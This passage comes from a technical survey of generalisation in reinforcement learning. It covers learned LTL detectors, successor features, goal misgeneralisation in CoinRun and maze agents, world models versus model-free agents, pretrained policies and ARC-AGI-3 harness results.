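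The rewriting rule depends on detecting when the agent has reached the egg, and most earlier methods assumed a perfect detector. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) trains the detector and the policy together from images. The only feedback is a reward of 1 when the agent fulfils the instruction and −1 when it makes fulfilment impossible. The method converts each training instruction into a small state machine. The detector's outputs determine the machine's state, which is used to predict the rewards, and the errors in those predictions are used to correct the detector. PPO trains the policy on the same experience.

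The detector may not learn to tell the symbols apart if it is trained on rewards alone. If every instruction that asked for an egg also asked for an apple, in either order, the detector could confuse the two and still predict every reward. Training on 10,000 different instructions makes such confusion less likely.

The table gives average returns, where 1 means the agent always succeeds. FlatWorld is a continuous plane with coloured zones in place of objects. The earlier method also learns without a perfect detector.

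| World and instructions | Learned detector | Perfect detector | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, sequences as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid, longer sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Grid, longer sequences with something to avoid | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| FlatWorld, longer sequences | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| FlatWorld, more sequences at once | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
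| FlatWorld, sequences with something to avoid | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The agents follow longer instructions than any they trained on, and they perform almost as well with a learned detector as with a perfect one. In FlatWorld's avoidance tasks, every method fails, even with a perfect detector. The learned detector is more than 95% accurate there, so the agents struggle with learning to carry out the instruction. The new instructions use only familiar symbols, each of which refers to the agent's location, and an unfamiliar kind of object would have no symbol.

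### Successor features

An ordinary value function mixes two things: what the agent will do, and how much reward that brings. Successor features separate them. Suppose that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features, such as picking up an apple or a key:

$$r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$$

Here φ(s) lists the features and w lists their weights. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect to collect after taking action a in state s:

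$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The value on the right follows because the weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the sum. An agent can learn ψ by bootstrapping, much as it learns Q, but with a list of features in place of the reward. When the reward changes, only w changes, so the agent can evaluate its old policies without taking another step in the environment.

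Suppose that policy A learned to collect apples and policy B learned to collect keys. Ignoring discounting, A's expected totals of apples and keys are (3, 0) and B's are (1, 2). A new reward gives 1 point for an apple and 2 for a key:

$$A: 3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 3, \qquad B: 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$$

The agent should follow B. If apples are worth 2 points and keys 1, A scores 6 and B scores 4. A is better whenever an apple is worth more than a key.

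Choosing between whole policies can't produce new behaviour. If every item costs a point, A and B both score −3, while standing still would score 0. A finer rule, generalised policy improvement, makes the choice afresh at every step:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\ \max_i\ \psi_i(s,a') \cdot w$$

With exact predictions, this never does worse than the best old policy, and it can do better. Suppose apples and keys are worth 1 point each, so A and B both score 3. The agent starts with B and collects an apple and two keys. If two apples are still within reach, the expected totals from there are (2, 0) for A and (0, 0) for B, so the agent switches to A and finishes with 5 points.

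The method fails when the new reward depends on something missing from the features. Suppose only gems now earn points, and B picks up two gems while A picks up none. The totals cover only apples and keys, so no choice of weights can reliably show that B is better. If an agent estimates the weights from examples in which the gems lay beside keys, it will put the weight on keys and go after them even where there are no gems.

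A weighted sum also can't express a reward for picking up apples only while holding a key, unless that combination has its own feature. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) acknowledge in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that choosing better training tasks doesn't remove this limit.

### Forward-backward representations

To avoid guessing which features will matter, an agent could use one feature for every state. It would then predict the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The action's value under any reward that depends on the state is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, a, s′) times the reward at s′.

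A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large for most environments. Forward-backward representations approximate it with two learned lists of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

F describes the future that follows an action, B describes a state that the agent might reach, and ρ is the share of the data in that state. Multiplying by the reward and summing over s′ gives

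$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[R(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

The list z therefore encodes the task, and the policy for that task takes the action with the highest F · z. Training needs no rewards from the environment. The agent draws many values of z and learns F, B and the matching policies from recorded behaviour. At test time, someone supplies the rewards for a sample of states, and the agent averages R(s)B(s) over the sample to find z. Bendib and colleagues used 5,120 states. If the learned predictions are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the learned features. As with the gems, the agent cannot represent other rewards exactly, so this guarantee does not cover them.

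Such agents are model-free only in a loose sense. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses "model-free" only for methods that condense future rewards into a value function or policy. It classes methods that condense future state transitions as multi-step model-based, and F and B fit that description because they predict which states a policy will visit. But the agent chooses actions by comparing their scores, as DQN does, and never generates a next state or searches through possible futures.

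### Zero-shot reinforcement learning in 2026

Researchers call these methods "zero-shot reinforcement learning", although the agent needs a set of states labelled with the new reward before it can act. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that zero-shot generalisation usually means the agent has no such data.

The recorded behaviour has to be varied as well. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze dataset with every leftward move removed. An agent with forward-backward representations overestimated the value of moves it had never seen and couldn't reach either of two goals. A version that lowered its estimates for unseen moves reached both.

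Bendib and colleagues looked at how these agents choose their training tasks. The usual method draws the weights z in a random direction. In the apples and keys example, equal weights give A and B the same score, so that task teaches nothing about which is better. The problem gets worse with more features. For weights of length 1 in a random direction, the average variance of returns across policies is

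$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\psi^\pi \cdot z)\big] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

where d is the number of features and the sum of the λ's is the total variance of the policies' feature totals. If that total is 10, the average variance is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000. The differences between good and bad behaviour become too small to stand out from training noise.

To fix this, they base the training tasks on behaviour in the data. They take a stretch of recorded play, add up its discounted features and scale the result to length 1 to get a set of weights. For B's totals of (1, 2), the weights would be (0.45, 0.89). They then fit a probability distribution to many such weights and draw the training tasks from it.

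This raised average performance by 20% on three simulated bodies that had to walk, run, jump or flip. It did better than random directions in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two. With 750 or more features, the standard agents nearly always failed on two of the bodies, while the new agents' performance stayed fairly steady. The test tasks were all forms of movement likely to appear in the data, so the benefit may be smaller for goals that require rarely recorded behaviour.

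These agents also struggle when the environment changes along with the goal. Grigsby and colleagues tested them on a grid of 81 coloured cells with a reward for each colour. In a fixed layout, the agents adapted to new rewards within six episodes. When training covered several layouts, they failed because they had no information about which layout they were in and learned a compromise between all the layouts.

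The researchers then added a network that infers the environment's dynamics from recent experience. On a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity, this cut the position error from 132.7 to 121.5. An agent trained without those variations had an error of 117.2 in the conditions it was trained in. Under wind and gravity outside the training range, the errors were 145.9 with the network, 151.6 without it, and 194.7 for the agent trained without variation. Their full method, MetaBFM, also trains on whatever rewards are available. It can match ordinary meta-learning on familiar kinds of reward and still adapt to unfamiliar ones.

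### When the agent learns the wrong goal

In all of these methods, someone tells the agent about the new goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers' goal stays the same, but in a new situation the agent competently pursues a different one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known example. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. In these levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided monsters and pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

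In a paper titled *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.5%. Since an agent can reach many of the coins just by heading right, the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

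The coin may still have had some influence, because the agents missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated they would if it were invisible.

The policy had learned to move right, but the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images, its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. Predicted value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it all 114 times.

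An agent learned a different kind of proxy in a maze with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

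### Wrong goal or lost skill?

An agent can fail on a new level because it has lost competence and falls into a pit, or because it competently does something else, clearing every pit but running past the coin. Both agents may earn nothing, so the return alone can't distinguish these failures. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that reached the end without the coin.

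They also proposed a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a simple rule that reacts only to the square ahead. On scripted paths in a grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

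Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting a badly written reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored poorly on the changed levels.

### Levels that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

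Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid using any rewards from the changed levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels and produced two guesses about what the reward was for, one matching the coin and the other the end of the level. A person picked the right one from a pair of images. After training for 100,000 steps on the changed levels with its own estimate of the reward, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% when it pursued both guesses without human help. The method isn't zero-shot, and the algorithm is proprietary.

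Two per cent may not be enough in other games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a mouse's cheese is in the top-left corner of a maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well produce this policy, which can fail completely when the cheese is usually elsewhere.

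Regret-based training favours levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. The mouse's regret is high on the rare levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often until it learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return is at most ε below optimal on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could then be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.

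The experiments used PPO agents in three small grid worlds and varied the share of levels where the true goal and the proxy called for different behaviour. Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% to succeed in two worlds and 1% in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1%. ACCEL, which edits stored levels, succeeded in all three worlds even when the share was one level in 100,000, but only with a solver that calculated the best possible return exactly.

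ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the world with keys and chests when it estimated regret from the agent's own play. The agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance, so the estimate missed much of its regret. When no training level separated the goals, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create such a level. The approach requires a reward that is still correct on these unusual levels.

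### Do the training data determine the goal?

On every original CoinRun level, reaching the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward. The training data therefore fit both goals, and only the designers knew which one they meant, so it may seem unfair to call the agent's goal wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

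Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not colour.

The objection is correct when no training level distinguishes the goals. Training longer on the same levels can't help then, because the missing information has to come from new levels, a person or a built-in preference of the network. But this doesn't explain every failure. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The exact corner no longer predicted the cheese's location perfectly, yet agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, domain randomisation also failed when a small share of levels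 contradicted the proxy. In both cases, the data favoured the true goal, but too weakly to change what the agent learned.

Agents can behave predictably even when their training data don't determine which goal they should choose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, though none had faced a choice between two objects in training. Using a single score per object for each agent, the researchers could predict which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs.

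These agents usually relied more on shape than colour, whereas colour mattered more in the choice between the gem and the line. Both studies used PPO and convolutional networks, so the preferred feature seems to depend on details of the images or training. Goals learned in the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common.

Brown and Young then built a simple model of how training changes an agent's preferences. They fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, but it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

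## Do learned world models or pretrained networks generalise better?

Neither learned world models nor pretrained networks generalise better in every setting. On new Procgen levels, an agent that learned a model of the game and planned with it scored 0.50, against 0.36 for a closely matched model-free agent. But standard world-model agents did worse than the better model-free methods when only the appearance of a scene changed. Pretraining matters most on tasks that an agent can't start learning by trial and error, such as finding a hidden object in Minecraft. By late 2026, several of the best systems for unfamiliar puzzle games used both, with a pretrained language model writing a model of each game as a program.

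A world model is an agent's learned model of its environment. A pretrained network has learned from a large collection of text, images, video or recorded behaviour before it starts on the agent's task. Training such a network with rewards can still be model-free.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve enough different goals. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history of the episode. A goal is a series of up to n subgoals, or a choice between two such series. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with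 probability at least 0.72.

The proof recovers the model by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge with an unknown probability p. The agent may aim either to land at most 60 of 100 jumps or to land more than 60. It can't change p, so a competent agent goes for the likelier outcome, and its action reveals which one that is. Repeating the question with other thresholds shows where the choice switches, which is close to 100p. The error of the resulting estimate is at most

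$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.22 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with 101. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 101 subgoals is 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. Few games played from images meet these conditions, since most of a platform level is off screen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn.

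The goals must also have more than one stage. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

In a small test with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on the failure rate.

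Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit world models. The first claim doesn't rule out model-free training, because the proof applies to any policy that is good enough, including one trained with PPO. The recovered model is implicit in the policy's choices, and the agent may never use it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that training a separate model is easier or leads to better results on new levels.

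The theorem covers new goals in one environment, so new levels are a different problem. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that adapting to enough changes in the environment requires a causal model. The two results imply that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Planning on new levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an explicit model helps in practice, using MuZero, an agent that learns a model and plans with it. From features of the current observation, the model predicts the reward, the value and the best action probabilities for each of the next few steps, but it doesn't predict images. MuZero chooses an action by searching through possible action sequences in this model, spending most of the search on the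 promising ones. The search results also serve as training targets for the policy.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent with the same code, network and replay memory but no model. They also built an intermediate agent that trained a five-step model but used Q-learning to act. All the agents trained on 500 hard levels of each Procgen game for 30 million frames. The table gives mean normalised scores on new levels.

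| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero that predicts its own later features | 0.64 |

Nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning came from training a model, without using it to plan. Learning to predict evidently improves the features, which is also the aim of the predictive losses described earlier. Using the model for search and for training the policy added the remaining 0.05.

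The last three agents have an extra loss that requires neither rewards nor labels. Anand and colleagues decoded MuZero's features into pictures to see what this loss changed. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero encoded the character's position precisely only for the current moment, while the version with reconstruction could predict it several steps ahead. The model trained only to predict rewards and values lacked details that it needed.

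Better learning doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal training scores, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels. The extra losses helped a great deal with 100 or more training levels but made little difference with only ten, so a better model didn't make up for a lack of variety in training.

The results on new tasks were less clear. The same kinds of agent learned Meta-World's robot tasks from images, with 10 training tasks in ML10 and 45 in ML45. The table gives success rates in per cent. The rows marked "after practice" show the rates after 10 million further steps on the test tasks.

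| Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML10, training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| ML10, new tasks, zero-shot | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| ML10, new tasks, after practice | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| ML45, training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| ML45, new tasks, zero-shot | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| ML45, new tasks, after practice | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

MuZero was ahead on new tasks in both zero-shot tests, but it still failed most of the time. Each test has only five new tasks, so succeeding on one more would account for the whole lead on ML10. Reconstruction, which had helped on Procgen, made almost no difference here.

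Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model learned from data about the training tasks and may emphasise whatever mattered for their rewards. On a new task, the agent must also find out what earns a reward, which it can't learn from a good model of how objects move. The agent also remembers only the last 15 frames, so it has little evidence to work from.

### When only the appearance changes

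Unfamiliar images can harm a planning agent more than a model-free one. If a new background distorts the features that the network computes from an image, a model-free agent uses the distorted features once, to choose its next action. A planning agent feeds them into its model, then feeds each prediction back in to predict the next step, so the error can grow.

*VIGOR* addresses this in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a space of learned features. During training, half of the images get a slight shift and the other half also get a strong alteration, by default an overlay of another picture. The model starts from the features of either kind of image and predicts the features ẑ over the next H steps. Its predictions must match the features z of the real later images, which have had only the slight shift:

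$$L = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+h} - z_{t+h} \rVert^2$$

A second loss keeps the features of a strongly altered image close to those of the slightly shifted version. The researchers trained every agent on plain images, then tested it with seven kinds of visual change. The table gives mean returns over ten runs.

| Agent | Kind | DeepMind Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | 626 | 41 |
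| SimGRL | Model-free | 710 | 40 |
| SVEA | Model-free | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Model-free | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model | 599 | 40 |
| Dr. G | World model | 624 | 54 |
| DreamerV3 | World model | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | World model | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | World model | 768 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | World model | 778 | 132 |

TD-MPC2 has the lowest score on both benchmarks, tied with SimGRL on Robosuite. But SimGRL, SVEA and SRM are designed to cope with visual changes, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are not. DrQ-v2 is a fairer comparison for these two world models because it has no special protection either. On the control suite, DreamerV3 scores above DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 scores below it. Having a world model therefore neither protects an agent from visual changes nor makes failure inevitable.

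With VIGOR's training, both world models beat every model-free agent in the table. The lead over SRM is 3% on the control suite and 44% on Robosuite. The Robosuite lead depends on a few high returns, though, and is only 16% by interquartile mean.

The researchers also removed one loss at a time, using two tasks per benchmark. On Robosuite, the agent kept 88% of its return without the loss on image features but only 46% without the loss on the model's predictions. This supports the explanation that errors build up inside the model. Applying the strong alteration to every image, as in the model-free approach, reduced the return on the control suite to 48% of VIGOR's. Camera rotation is still difficult for VIGOR because it changes the geometry of the scene as well as its appearance.

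Learned models have done worse in other settings too. The universal horizon model described earlier fell far behind recorded returns in the humanoid maze. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-World Models* that a single model also has trouble covering tasks that look and behave differently. They divide the model into modules that specialise in groups of tasks. One such agent averaged 110% of human performance on 26 Atari games, close to the 114% of 26 separately trained agents, with half as many parameters. But it had trained on all 26 games, so this tests how much one model can hold rather than whether it generalises.

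### Pretrained image encoders and video models

The simplest way to use pretraining is to freeze a network trained on millions of photographs and train only a policy on its features. Results are mixed when an environment's appearance changes. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) found that a frozen encoder helped model-free agents cope with new colours and backgrounds. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit for agents that learn a world model. A network trained to recognise photographs can discard details that an agent needs to act, and a policy trained on its frozen features can't recover them.

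Pretraining on video also covers how scenes change. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a robot policy called DreamZero on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Given recent images and an instruction, it predicts the coming frames together with the movements that would produce them. The prediction splits into two parts:

$$\pi(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = \pi(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times \pi(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

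After each short burst of movement, the system replaces its predicted frames with the ones the camera recorded. This prevents errors from accumulating, as they do in other world models.

On real robots facing new tasks and surroundings, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading vision-language-action models, which start from networks trained on still images and text. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what DreamZero has learned about physical motion. In their example, a vision-language-action model may interpret an instruction to untie a shoelace correctly but can't carry it out if its robot data contain no such movement.

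DreamZero is both a pretrained network and a world model, so the comparison doesn't show how much pretraining and world modelling each contribute. It also learned by imitation, not from rewards. The videos it learned from may well show people tying and untying their shoes, so a task that is new to the robot may not be new to the network.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained policy

A language model can act as a policy, with the text or images so far as its observation and the next piece of text as its action. PPO and similar algorithms can then make rewarded outputs more likely, as they do in games. This training is still model-free because it doesn't teach the network to predict its environment, although pretraining may already have taught it much about how that environment works.

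In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to copy correct answers. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Another test changed the colours of the suits. Training with rewards improved the results under both changes, while supervised fine-tuning made them worse. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task when directions were expressed in a new way.

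Rewards weren't sufficient on their own, though, because the network didn't produce answers in a usable form without some supervised fine-tuning first. Making 24 from four cards is also a well-known puzzle, so the pretraining data probably included it, along with the usual values of the cards. The test rule may therefore have appeared in pretraining, even though it was left out of fine-tuning.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for a robot policy. PPO generalised better than imitation to unfamiliar objects and instructions, and to changes in how the robot had to carry out the movement. The two methods handled changes in appearance about equally well.

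The study that most clearly separates pretraining from reinforcement learning used Minecraft. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy to imitate recorded play. They then trained it with PPO on about 100,000 generated tasks, such as approaching an object, breaking a block or hunting an animal. Each goal was specified by an image from a different viewpoint with the target marked, so the agent had to work out where that view was relative to its own. Sometimes the target was out of sight at the start, and the agent could locate it only from landmarks visible in both views.

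PPO received a reward for completing the task and a penalty for moving too far from the imitating policy:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi,\, \pi_{\text{imitation}}\big]$$

The average success rate rose from 7% after imitation to 28% after PPO. In archery, it rose from under 1% to 28%. Policies trained without the imitation stage failed altogether, and those trained without the penalty improved at first and then collapsed.

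Imitation gave the agent just enough skill to earn some rewards, and PPO made success more frequent. Neither stage did much alone, so the results can't be neatly divided between them. The comparison is between the same policy before and after PPO, so it also can't show what more imitation on those 100,000 tasks would have achieved.

The kind of pretraining also mattered. STEVE-1, an earlier Minecraft agent that takes its goals as sentences, went through the same PPO training, but its performance stayed near zero. Cai and colleagues argue that a sentence doesn't help the agent find something it can't see.

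Cai and colleagues then tested the policy without further training in two other simulators and on a small wheeled robot, translating its keyboard and mouse commands into the controls for each. PPO improved performance in all three. It raised the robot's success at finding a ball by up to 41%, but the robot still hit obstacles and often failed to reach more distant targets. The policy transferred slightly even before PPO, which they credit to an image encoder that had seen many kinds of textures. The encoder helped the policy recognise unfamiliar scenes, and PPO in Minecraft seems to have improved its ability to relate one view to another.

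### Transfer in language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also depend on incidental features of their training. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) studied models that process tables by calling a series of tools, choosing between two possible calls at each step. The model sees either a full view, which shows the contents of all the tables made so far, or a compact view, which shows only those needed for the next step.

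A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from correct examples with four steps each. In the full view, it completed 20 of 20 new four-step workflows, 5 of 20 with eight steps, and none of 20 with sixteen. The same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step workflows in the compact view, so length alone does not explain the failures. In the full view, it picked the right call on the later steps only 50% of the time, even when each step began from a correct state. The extra tables on the screen made it fail, much as a new background makes a game-playing agent fail.

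Training on long workflows didn't remove the problem. In each of three training runs, models trained on sixteen-step workflows in the compact view completed all 50 test workflows in that view but none of the same 50 in the full view.

A larger pretrained model, with 27 billion parameters, completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows in the full view without any training on these workflows. The models differ in more than size, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

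Nie and colleagues used supervised learning, so their results may not carry over to training with rewards. The compact view also gives the model a hint by showing which tables matter. In a separate experiment with simulated science tasks, training on the compact view improved accuracy in both views. Whether skills transfer seems to depend on how the observations are built.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game while playing it. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no reward along the way. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many were taken by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100%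 means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as those people. Later levels build on earlier ones and count more towards the score, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

Most of the agents described so far need far more practice than this scoring allows. PPO is typically trained on a single Procgen game for 25 million steps, and an agent that needed even a small fraction of that would score close to zero.

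Pretrained language models also did badly at first. On the organisers' semi-private games, the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model scored 13.3% on the 25 public games. Changing the harness, the software that supplies a model with observations, tools and memory, soon produced much higher scores.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the language model write a world model. It works in a loop:

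1. Decide which coloured cells form objects, and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. Run the program on everything that has happened so far, and correct it where its predictions are wrong.
4. Plan a series of actions inside the program, carry them out, and return to the first step if something unexpected happens.

Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Schema got a second run with a stronger model or setting on any game where it scored below 80, and the better result counted.

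A world model written as a program can be learned from few observations because there are far fewer likely programs than possible networks. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns such programs using explicit probabilities. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules for a game, with rules such as "touching yellow is fatal". It replays its recent actions under each candidate to see how often the predicted events match what happened, then keeps the better candidates and changes them one rule at a time. It explores by seeking collisions whose outcomes the candidates predict differently, similar to how EDE uses disagreement between value estimates.

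Other systems take a similar approach. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a single agent that writes and runs a simulator of each game and keeps notes between games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this system. It scored 13.3% alone, but with a different budget. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that another system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

Schema doesn't change the network's weights, so the entire improvement comes from how the system uses what pretraining provided. Like AdA, it adapts through its memory. But a harness usually changes several things at once, and an explicit world model isn't the only change that helps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of the game once that record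 grew too long. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Newer models need less help. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with the organisers' standard harness, which lets the model carry notes forward. The model scored 99.9% with a provider-specific set-up, according to EconoTimes (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with such a set-up in results released on 4 December.

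It is hard to tell how new these games are to a pretrained network. Even an unpublished game may use keys, doors, switches and pushable blocks, which are common in the games and code that language models learn from. Models trained after March may also have seen the public games, and developers can adjust their harnesses to suit those games.

The competition run alongside the benchmark is a stricter test. It uses undisclosed games and limits each entry to one graphics processor and nine hours, without internet access, so entrants can't use the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%.
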